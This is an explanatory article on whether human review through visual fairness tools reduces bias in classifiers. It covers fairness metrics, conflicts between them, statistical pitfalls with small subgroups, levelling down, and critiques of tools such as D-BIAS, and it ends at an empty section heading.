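# Visual feedback and human review as a way to remove bias from classifiers

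## How human review is meant to remove bias from a classifier

A classifier is a trained model that sorts cases into categories, such as accept or reject. Lenders use classifiers to screen loan applications, employers use them to filter résumés, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These models can treat groups of people differently. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a criminal justice risk-assessment tool that was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk.

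A common way to address bias in a classifier is to have a person review it. Software shows how the model treats each group, usually in charts. The reviewer then changes the data or the model until the gap between groups narrows, or checks the model's recommendations one at a time and overrules the bad ones. Whether this works has to be tested, because people who see a gap may not reduce it, and a reduction on the screen may not hold for other data or other measures.

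### Where the bias comes from

Developers build a classifier from past cases. Each case has features, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label that records the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm finds patterns that link features to labels, and the finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision, for example to accept applicants who score 0.5 or above and reject the rest. Developers normally keep some cases back for testing. Suresh and Guttag describe a loan model with 1,000 past cases, of which 600 are used for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

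Bias can enter through a skewed sample. About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. Even a sample that mirrors the population contains fewer examples of a minority than of the majority, so the model has less data to learn from for that minority.

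The labels may be biased too. In the introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2019) give the example of an employer who wants to predict who will do well and might use performance reviews as the label. The model then inherits whatever prejudice the managers had. Their second example is harder because nobody can directly observe who commits crimes. Developers of risk tools for courts use arrests instead, so discriminatory policing biases the labels.

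A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which it is legally or morally suspect to base unequal treatment. Deleting it from the data rarely removes the bias, because other features, called proxies, carry much of the same information. For instance, the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but it also helps predict how well they would do in a programming job, so deleting it too would make the classifier less accurate. Many weak correlations can also add up. The same book's chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website is weak evidence of gender but hundreds of visits together can reveal it fairly reliably. A model can therefore make essentially the same decisions without the protected attribute.

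The remedy for bias depends on its source, and biases from different sources could look much alike on a chart. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more, retrains the model and sees it improve. A colleague has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable. Adding more women to his data changes nothing, because the labels are ratings by people who favoured men, and more labels from the same source carry the same prejudice.

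### Measuring the gap

Three open-source toolkits come up repeatedly in this field. AI Fairness 360, a Python package from IBM, computes more than 70 fairness measures and includes nine algorithms for reducing bias (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, *AI Fairness 360*, 2018). Fairlearn, a Python library that began at Microsoft, does a similar job (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). The What-If Tool, from Google, is a visual interface for probing a trained model with little or no coding (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, *The What-If Tool*, 2019).

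These tools display a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in a classifier's outcomes or errors. For example, a hypothetical hiring model might have evaluated 100 men and 100 women, with 50 qualified people in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| All people accepted | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

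The simplest comparison, the demographic parity ratio (DPR), does not account for qualifications. It is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, here 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts. It is 45/50 = 0.90 for men and 35/50 = 0.70 for women. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between the two groups' rates, which here is 0.20.

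The average odds difference (AOD) also counts mistakes in the applicant's favour. The model accepts 15/50 = 0.30 of unqualified men and 10/50 = 0.20 of unqualified women, so the gap between its false positive rates is 0.10. The AOD is the average of the two gaps, (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15, and 0 means no gap. Fairlearn has a measure that takes the larger of the same two gaps, which would be 0.20.

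The model classifies 80 of the men and 75 of the women correctly, for an overall accuracy of 77.5 percent. That figure doesn't show that the model rejects qualified women three times as often as qualified men.

Calculating the EOD and AOD requires knowing who is qualified. In practice, that information comes from the labels, so any bias in the labels carries over into both metrics. The DPR doesn't need labels, but many people wrongly treat a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* objects that this cutoff comes from US federal employment law, where falling below it is only preliminary evidence of discrimination, and that it has no validity elsewhere.

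### The loop

The tools differ in detail but share a procedure. Software measures the model's outcomes by group and displays them. A person judges whether a gap is unfair and worth closing, and then intervenes. The developer retrains the model if the intervention requires it. The software measures the outcomes again, and the person either stops or repeats the process.

Wexler and colleagues illustrate this with 500 census records and two models that predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Breaking the results down by sex shows that both models predict a high income for a much larger share of men than of women. The records contain the same imbalance, so the user has to decide whether the problem lies in the models or in the world, and whether either calls for a correction. If the user asks for equal rates, the tool raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women. The user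 can also set each threshold by hand, and the table of results updates at once.

Bellamy and colleagues report that early mock-ups of IBM's web demonstration overwhelmed even people who knew AI, because users had to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a fairness measure before they saw anything. The designers reduced the first step to choosing one of three datasets. The site then charts five measures with colour-coded ranges and, once the user picks a mitigation algorithm, compares the results before and after mitigation.

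Bias mitigation is any change to data, training or outputs that aims to reduce a disparity. To change the data, a person can add cases from an underrepresented group or correct labels that look wrong. Reweighing, one of the algorithms in AI Fairness 360, keeps every case but changes how much each counts in training, based on its combination of group and label. If the data include fewer qualified women than they would if sex and qualification were unrelated, each qualified woman counts for more.

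A person can also adjust features and the links between them. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) let users mark individual loan decisions as fair or unfair and adjust the weight of each feature, then retrain the model on that feedback. In *D-BIAS*, a tool by Ghai and Mueller (2022), the user deletes or weakens causal links, shown as arrows in a diagram, and the software generates new data to match.

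Developers can instead leave the data unchanged and add a constraint to training, such as a cap on the difference between groups' false negative rates (the shares of qualified people whom the model rejects). The algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that meets the constraint. There are many mitigation methods, and choosing one is itself an intervention. *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation* (Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs several mitigation algorithms and sorts people by outcome: those whose outcome stays the same under every algorithm, those who always gain, those who always lose, and those whose outcome depends on the algorithm. The user then gives an opinion on sample cases from the last group, and the tool can recommend the algorithm that best fits those opinions.

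Moving a threshold is the quickest intervention because it needs no retraining. It also shows why the loop includes a second measurement. Suppose someone lowers the women's threshold in the invented hiring model until it accepts 60 women instead of 45. The DPR is now a perfect 1. If ten of the 15 additional women are qualified, the other gaps close too. If only five are qualified, the EOD is still 0.10, and the model now accepts unqualified women more often than unqualified men, at 0.40 against 0.30.

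### Adjusting the model and reviewing its decisions

All of these interventions are forms of model adjustment, in which a person changes the data, features, weights or model, and the change affects every later case. In decision review, the model stays as it is, and a person accepts or overrides its outputs one case at a time, as a loan officer or a parole board might. For example, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses an experiment on parole decisions to test whether visual explanations of an AI's possible ethnic bias lead the people it advises to decide more fairly.

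Adjusting a model and reviewing its decisions require different abilities. The hiring model in the example rejects 55 women, 15 of them qualified. Someone who adjusts the model can lower a threshold without knowing which 15 are qualified. A decision reviewer who wants qualified women to be accepted at the same rate as qualified men has to go through the 55 files one by one and pick out ten of those 15, preferably without accepting many of the other 40. Success at one job is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

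In Taka and colleagues' work, users judge one loan at a time, but their judgements are fed back into the model's training, so they are adjusting the model rather than reviewing decisions.

### The case for involving a person

Algorithms can carry out many of these interventions without human help. The main argument for involving a person is that fairness depends on context. Taka and colleagues count more than 20 fairness measures that often conflict, none of them universally accepted. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* attributes such conflicts to different understandings of fairness, which no mathematical method can reconcile. Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and Taka and colleagues want lay people, not only AI experts, to have a say in that choice.

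People also know things that the data omit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an early medical model that linked asthma to a lower risk of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but probably arose because asthmatic patients more often received in-patient care. Using the prediction to decide whom to admit would have been a serious mistake, which a clinician could have spotted. Ghai and Mueller apply similar reasoning to discrimination. A postcode may link race to a loan decision, and they argue that judging whether that link is fair requires knowledge of the domain.

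Other proposals stress detection and repair. *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025) uses quick yes-or-no judgements on charts from non-experts. Like similar proposals, it rests on the hope that people will catch harms that automated systems might overlook. Pradhan and Li argue in *Human-in-the-loop Bias Mitigation in Data Science* that reporting that bias exists is not enough to locate its sources, and that people need to work directly on the errors in the data.

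Ghai and Mueller also expect gains in trust and accountability, since people tend to trust a system they can tinker with. Vejsbjerg and colleagues add that an organisation can log people's choices and open them to scrutiny. These may well be real benefits, but they are separate from reducing disparity. A person could trust the model more after using such a tool even if it still treats women exactly as it did before.

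The argument from context shows that someone must decide what counts as fair, but not that a person looking at charts will decide well or that the change they make will have the effect they want. Weerts and colleagues hold that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right response is sometimes not to deploy it.

### Four steps that must all succeed

For model adjustment to work, the person has to notice the disparity, understand it, and choose a change that helps. The change then has to help on held-out data, meaning cases used neither to train the model nor to guide the person who adjusted it. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole procedure would succeed only about two times in five. The real rates are unknown and the steps are surely not independent, but the example shows why good results on one step are weak evidence that the whole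 procedure works.

A reviewer can miss a problem because the display leaves out the relevant group. A chart that compares men with women will not reveal a problem confined to older women. A reviewer can also notice a gap but misunderstand its cause. Suresh and Guttag's imaginary recruiter saw the gap, wrongly attributed it to a shortage of data and chose a useless remedy. Even a reviewer who understands the problem can pick a change that closes one gap and opens another, as with the lowered threshold.

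The last step, testing the adjusted model on separate records, is the easiest to overlook because the gap may already have disappeared on screen. Of the 500 census records in Wexler and colleagues' example, 161 describe women, and 18 of those women had high incomes. Changing the prediction for one of those 18 moves the measured true positive rate for women by more than five percentage points. Someone who tries many adjustments on so few records and keeps whichever one closes the gap may only be fitting the model to chance patterns in that sample. Taka and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 30,000 loan records to test their retrained models.

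## What a displayed disparity can and cannot tell a reviewer

A reviewer can read an accurate chart correctly and still make a classifier worse. Some of the reasons are mathematical, and no display can remove them. Others come from what current tools don't show, and better tools could help with those.

### Fairness measures that conflict

The COMPAS tool scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

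Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were true, and that the second made some gap in error rates unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, known as the base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. Here the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV other people. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

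FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose both groups had a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35. The FPR would then be 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. A reviewer who closed that gap would have to create one in the PPV or the FNR.

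Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. Their first condition is that among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent of each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms, and reviewing decisions instead of adjusting the model does not avoid the conflict.

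Equal acceptance rates are a separate goal, and they can conflict with equal error rates even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B. A perfect classifier accepts exactly those 70 people. Another classifier accepts 35 people from each group, taking the qualified ones first.

| | Perfect classifier | 35 from each group |
|---|---|---|
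| Qualified people accepted in A | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Qualified people accepted in B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Unqualified people accepted in A | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Unqualified people accepted in B | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| DPR | 0.4 | 1 |
| EOD | 0 | 0.30 |

The perfect classifier's DPR of 0.4 would look alarming on a chart. The alternative raises the DPR to 1 by rejecting 15 qualified people in A and accepting 15 unqualified people in B.

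A better display could show every measure at once, so the reviewer sees one gap widen as another narrows. The reviewer's choice between measures would still depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In cancer screening, for example, a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. A reviewer can also question the base rates. When arrests are used to measure crime, biased policing may explain part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent.

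### Groups missing from the chart

A chart with bars for men, women, Black people and white people can show equal acceptance rates even when the model rejects every Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, they describe a classifier that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of the people in each of the chart's groups, so the DPR is 1 for both sex and race.

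The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common mitigation methods, including reweighting, often equalise outcomes on each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps where attributes intersect.

Adding a bar for every combination of protected attributes soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d attributes, so ten attributes produce 1,024. An imperfect model also can't be fair to every conceivable group, because it is always unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassified. Someone has to decide which groups matter, and a person who knows who has faced discrimination in that setting is well placed to decide.

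Software can then search among those groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case but showed that ordinary learning algorithms can often do it. In their method, one algorithm looks for the subgroup with the worst violation while another adjusts the classifier in response. They tried it on records of 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race, and obtained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups. However, they measured those rates on the same records they used for training.

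### Gaps that arise by chance

Finer subgroups contain fewer people, and small groups produce large gaps by chance. Suppose a model accepts 20 of the 40 people in a subgroup. The standard error of that 50 percent rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. Based on a 95 percent confidence interval, the model's acceptance rate for such people in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent.

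Summary figures can also exaggerate disparities. Suppose ten subgroups of 40 people each all have a true acceptance rate of 50 percent. The lowest observed rate would typically be about 38 percent and the highest about 62 percent, giving a DPR of about 0.6 even though no disparity exists. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of the spread between groups exaggerate it in this way, especially when some groups are small. In the Adult census data, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people. In an example using those data, conventional measures indicated a statistically significant disparity, but it was no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for the exaggeration.

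A subgroup can also be too small to distinguish even blatant discrimination from chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model rejects 90 percent of all applicants, a subgroup in which everyone is rejected needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level. The lack of a significant gap therefore does not prove that the model treats a subgroup fairly.

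A reviewer who compares more groups should expect more false alarms. If there are no real disparities, about five of 100 comparisons will look significant at the 5 percent level. Even with ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

People who explore data through charts do mistake chance patterns for real ones. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave users synthetic data with known patterns, and more than 60 percent of the insights they reported were false. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that participants in such studies have no incentive to be cautious. They offered 180 people bonuses for good decisions and asked them to judge which of 12, 16 or 20 sales regions were profitable, based on a tenth of each region's stores.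 People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves made fewer false positives than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons, but more than a corrected test. People who saw only the raw data points did worse than the uncorrected test. Participants did not become noticeably stricter as the number of charts grew. Neither experiment involved fairness, but a reviewer who scans subgroup charts for disparities is doing much the same task.

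Better displays could therefore help a good deal. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging that gives a confidence interval for every subgroup, leaves out groups below a size the user sets, and corrects for the number of comparisons. They also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results. In their chest X-ray example, the model wrongly cleared sick patients at different rates across racial groups, yet it ranked patients about equally well within each group. That suggests the gap came from applying one threshold to everyone, which a chart of error rates alone would not reveal. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags, and the method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only disparities that exceed sampling noise.

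A reviewer can contribute an expectation formed before seeing the data. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023), some participants drew the relationship they expected before they saw a scatterplot. They made 21 percent more correct inferences and 12 percent fewer false discoveries than people who gave their view only afterwards. A reviewer can also collect more records on a small group, and no change to the display can substitute for those records.

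### Fitting the model to the display

Repeated adjustment can produce false improvements in much the same way. Suppose a reviewer tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true gap of ten points between groups, and chance shifts each displayed gap with a standard deviation of five points. If those shifts were independent, the smallest displayed gap would typically be about two points. Real versions run on the same records, so their errors would be partly correlated and the effect would be smaller, but the version with the smallest displayed gap would still tend to look better than it is.

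The display can also bias the review by influencing the reviewer's judgement. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem double use of data. A model displays something it learned from the training data, and the user takes it into account when giving feedback. The software then treats that feedback as independent evidence, so it counts the same data twice.

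Suppose the model estimates an 80 percent probability that a feature is relevant, which is odds of 4 to 1. A user with no opinion about the feature sees this and agrees. If the software treats the answer as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the estimate rises to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, although the user has added no information. Daee and colleagues propose a correction that divides the user's odds by the displayed odds, assuming that users rationally combine what they know with what they see. Here the result is 1, so the estimate stays at 80 percent. If the user had answered 90 percent, or 9 to 1, the software would multiply the displayed odds by 9/4 and arrive at 90 percent.

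Daee and colleagues tested the method on 48 students and researchers and analysed the results from 45. The model learned to predict star ratings from 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products, and participants used sliders to judge how relevant 70 keywords were. For 22 participants, the sliders started at the model's own estimates. On 4,649 other reviews, the model's mean squared error was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with this group's raw feedback and 1.705 after the correction, which improved the result for all 22. The raw feedback was useful despite the double counting, but the correction increased the reduction in error by about two-fifths. This is good evidence that double counting happens, but it is weak evidence of how much damage it does in fairness work, where a reviewer may go through many rounds and the target is a gap between groups.

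Held-out data protect against both problems, but Daee and colleagues point out that a validation set effectively becomes more training data once a user changes the model in response to its results on that set. Tools could help by withholding a final test set until the reviewer has finished and by recording how many versions the reviewer tried. The most valuable thing the reviewer can add is knowledge from outside the data, such as how an employer came to record a feature, because it doesn't depend on chance patterns in the sample.

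### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap can also close on held-out data without anyone in the worse-off group benefiting. In the invented hiring model, the EOD would fall from 0.20 to 0 if the model accepted ten more qualified women, but also if it rejected ten more qualified men.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second route levelling down. They imagine a screening system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers flag more Black patients as high-risk until any further loss of accuracy would be unacceptable, but a gap remains. The developers could close it by switching some white patients from high-risk to low-risk. The system would then miss more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

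Mitigation algorithms can level down without anyone intending it. To meet an equality constraint with the least loss of accuracy, an algorithm changes the decisions the model is least sure about, some in favour of the worse-off group and others against the better-off group. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, results improved for the disadvantaged group and got worse for the advantaged one.

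The outcome seems to depend on the type of data. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision in which most methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as income and credit records, and found that disadvantaged groups gained. Counting only changes with a large effect size, their true positive rate rose in 22 to 88 percent of tasks, depending on the method, while that of advantaged groups fell in 25 to 63 percent.

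Such a trade may be justified when an employer has ten jobs to fill, because more offers to women mean fewer to men. Loans and diagnoses need not work that way, and a person who knows the setting can judge whether one group has to lose for another to gain. Chen and colleagues also tried applying the leading method only to the disadvantaged groups. These groups benefited and the others lost nothing, while the overall share of favourable decisions was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

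Levelling down can also occur in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement reduced the disparities measured under it. The system also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

A single figure for the gap doesn't show which groups gained or lost, but displaying each group's rates before and after the change would. Developers can also make avoiding harm to any group part of the goal. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a condition that no group may do worse than under the original model. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates, such as requiring the system to detect at least a certain share of cancers in every group. Someone still has to set that minimum and decide how many false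 alarms are acceptable to reach it.

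## Demonstrations in which the tool's authors adjust the model

Most of the evidence that people can reduce bias with visual tools comes from the researchers who built the tools. They choose a dataset with a disparity, use their own software to reduce it, and report the disparity before and after. This is a sensible first test, since a tool that doesn't work for its builders is not worth testing with other users. What else a demonstration shows depends on what the researchers compared their result with and which data they measured it on.

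### Adding training cases where the errors differ

Wang, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *An Interactive Approach to Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning*, tried to close a gap in accuracy between men and women by letting a user choose which cases to add to the training data. They used 30,757 loan records from the lender Home Credit, setting aside 7,689 for testing and another 3,074 to guide the user. They trained a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between two categories, to predict which clients would have trouble repaying. The model started with 200 training cases and was about six percentage points less accurate for men than for women.

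The user first compared box plots for men and women to find variables whose distributions differed, such as the age of the client's car and family status. The software then drew two columns of scatterplots, one for each sex, with a pair of these variables on the axes of each plot. Background colours showed what the model predicted in each area, and triangles marked the clients it had misclassified. Where the triangles fell differently for men and women, the user selected that area and added 20 training cases from it. The user could also add cases from areas where the model made many mistakes for both sexes, or where the boundary between its predictions was unclear. The model then trained again on the larger set, and the user looked at new plots.

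The gap in accuracy between men and women shrank quickly. Accuracy for men rose within two rounds, so the gap did not shrink only because the model became worse for women. Adding the same number of randomly chosen cases did not have the same effect.

That comparison suggests that the choice of cases mattered, not just their number, but it doesn't show that a person had to make the choice. The user could see each client's sex and the model's mistakes, and random selection used neither. A short program could count the errors for men and women in each area of a plot and draw 20 cases from wherever the difference was largest. A simpler one could add only men. Wang and colleagues tested neither program, so their result doesn't show whether the user's insight helped or whether any method that targeted the worse-served group would have worked.

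One user ran the procedure, and there was no user study. With only 200 starting cases, another random draw might have produced a different gap, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They also had almost 20,000 other labelled training records. Someone with that many labels would normally train on all of them, so the method makes most sense where labels are expensive to collect.

A gap in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Suppose 10 percent of women and 16 percent of men have trouble repaying. A model that predicts no trouble for anyone is correct for 90 percent of the women and 84 percent of the men. Its accuracy differs by six points between the groups, but its EOD and AOD are both 0 because it accepts every applicant. Wang and colleagues call the loan data a testbed and say that the bias they perceived may not be a significant problem in the real world.

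### Editing causes in D-BIAS

Ghai and Mueller intervene earlier, by rewriting the training data. Their tool, D-BIAS, builds a causal graph that users can edit. It first links every pair of variables, then removes the links between variables that are statistically independent, either on their own or after accounting for other variables. It uses a set of rules to set the direction of the remaining links. It then fits a regression to predict each variable from its direct causes, and uses the coefficients as the strengths of the links.

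The statistical tests cannot determine the direction of every link, so the user corrects the graph. In the graph for a sample of 3,000 records from the Adult census data, Ghai and Mueller had to deal with seven links that had no direction. They also reversed an arrow that ran from marital status to gender, since marital status cannot determine a person's gender. After each correction, a bar shows whether the new graph fits the data better or worse.

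To judge fairness, the user next asks for every path from the protected attribute to the outcome. Ghai and Mueller found four paths from gender to income. They kept the arrow from working hours to income because they considered it fair that longer hours lead to a higher income. They deleted the arrows from gender to working hours, type of employer and marital status.

The software then generates new values for every variable that lies downstream of an edited arrow, using this equation:

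y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

Here y is the new value, the xᵢ are its direct causes, the βᵢ are the strengths of their arrows, and ε is a constant from the regression. The user sets αᵢ, where 1 leaves an arrow unchanged, 0.65 weakens it by 35 percent, 0 deletes it, and anything above 1 strengthens it. Each rᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as xᵢ, so noise of a similar size replaces any influence the user removes.

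Suppose half the people in a dataset are men, and weekly hours equal 35 + 5x, where x is 1 for men and 0 for women. Men then work 40 hours and women 35. If the user weakens the arrow from gender to hours by 40 percent, men average 35 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 39 hours and women 36, so the gap falls from five hours to three. If the user deletes the arrow, both groups average 37.5 hours.

Finally, the software rescales each new variable so that its overall distribution stays close to the original. This keeps the total number of high earners roughly constant, so any increase among women requires a decrease among men. In the Adult data, the share of high earners rose from 12 to 21 percent among women and fell from 31 to about 27 percent among men.

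### What the edits achieved

Ghai and Mueller ran D-BIAS on three datasets. They compared the rewritten records with a baseline that only deletes the protected attribute. This is a weak baseline because proxies for the attribute usually preserve much of the bias. Each cell in the table gives the baseline figure first, then the result after editing.

| | Invented hiring data (gender) | Adult Income (gender) | COMPAS (race) |
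|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| Accuracy | 77% → 77% | 82% → 75% | 67% → 63% |
| F1 score | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Parity gap | 11.12 → 1.66 | 19.32 → 6.24 | 12.07 → 11.12 |
| Individual bias | 19.09 → 12.93 | 17.92 → 4.80 | 33.90 → 2.19 |
| Accuracy gap | 4.14 → 2.99 | 14.35 → 0.88 | 0.17 → 0.44 |
| False negative rate gap | 14.26 → 1.37 | 17.98 → 2.33 | 23.07 → 0.68 |
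| False positive rate gap | 6.82 → 3.63 | 22.53 → 1.90 | 16.89 → 1.55 |
| Data distortion | 0% → 6% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 13% |

The parity gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' shares of positive outcomes. Individual bias is the average percentage of a record's nearest neighbours that have a different outcome. The F1 score is an alternative to accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Data distortion measures how much the new records differ from the old ones.

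On the Adult data, the parity gap fell by about two-thirds and accuracy fell by seven points. Only about a quarter of the sample had high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also have been right about 75 percent of the time. The F1 score suggests that the new model did more than that, but the loss is larger than it first appears. Some loss is unavoidable because Ghai and Mueller measure accuracy against the original outcomes, and the edits were meant to depart from those.

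The COMPAS result is a partial failure. The parity gap hardly moved, and the accuracy gap rose but stayed below half a point. Ghai and Mueller say that gaps can survive because the data omit a proxy or because linear equations are too simple. Age may be another reason. White defendants in these records were older on average than Black defendants, which Ghai and Mueller attributed to skewed sampling. They removed the arrow between age and race while correcting the graph, before the stage at which edits change the data, so the recorded ages stayed the same. If age helps predict reoffending, the rewritten outcomes would still differ by race.

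The larger problem is that Ghai and Mueller calculate the parity gap from the rewritten records, not from a classifier's decisions. The software weakens the connection between gender and income, writes new incomes and then counts them. The drop in the gap from 19.32 to 6.24 confirms that the editing worked as designed, but it doesn't show how many women a model trained on those records would accept.

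The other measures need similar care. Once an edit affects the outcome variable, a regression equation generates the new outcomes, so people with similar features tend to get the same outcome whether or not the equation is fair. That could explain why individual bias on COMPAS fell from 33.90 to 2.19 while the parity gap did not change. The gaps in error rates do come from a trained classifier, but Ghai and Mueller do not specify whether they count its errors against the original outcomes or the new ones. If they used the new ones, the classifier had an easier task, which could have lowered the error rates for both groups and narrowed the gap between them.

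The hiring data provide the clearest test because Ghai and Mueller created the bias themselves. They invented 4,000 candidates and made gender affect job offers both directly and through the candidate's degree subject. Men got the job 26 percent of the time and women 15 percent. Deleting the direct arrow cut the gap from 11 percentage points to six, and deleting the arrow from gender to degree subject removed nearly all the rest with almost no loss of accuracy. The automatically generated graph also contained a false link between test scores and grades, probably because Ghai and Mueller had deliberately left out scholastic aptitude, which influences both. However, they generated the data with linear equations, the same type that D-BIAS fits, and real records may not follow such equations.

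### A user study with the result fixed in advance

Ghai and Mueller also recruited eight graduate students and two software engineers. Most of the ten had studied computer science but had no background in fairness or visualisation. Each participant used D-BIAS and a comparison tool, in random order, to find and reduce bias in the Adult data. The comparison tool followed the workflow of AI Fairness 360, with one button to measure bias and another to remove it.

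The second button simulated an algorithm. After a short pause that imitated computation, it displayed the figures that D-BIAS produces when someone deletes every unfair arrow. This was reasonable for Ghai and Mueller's purpose, which was to compare how people felt about the two approaches when the results were equal. But the study cannot show whether people reduce bias better than an algorithm, because a participant who made every edit the researchers considered right would only match the button's results.

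All ten participants completed five tasks with a moderator available throughout. The last task was to debias the data. Ghai and Mueller report the participants' answers to 13 questions on five-point scales, but not the gaps that remained after the participants' own edits. D-BIAS scored higher on trust, accountability and interpretability, while the comparison tool scored better on usability and mental workload. All five differences were statistically significant.

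Even the ratings need some caution. One question on accountability was whether the system or the participant's input deserved the credit or blame for reducing bias. Someone who has just edited a graph will naturally claim more of it than someone who pressed a button, whether or not the edits were good. Two participants also worried that a biased user could misuse the tool.

Ghai and Mueller conclude from these ratings and their own test results that D-BIAS improves fairness and fosters trust and accountability. Ghai (2023) repeats the claim in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*. But the tool's authors made the edits that improved fairness, and the trust ratings came from ten other people whose edits nobody scored.

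### Removing features and finding subgroups

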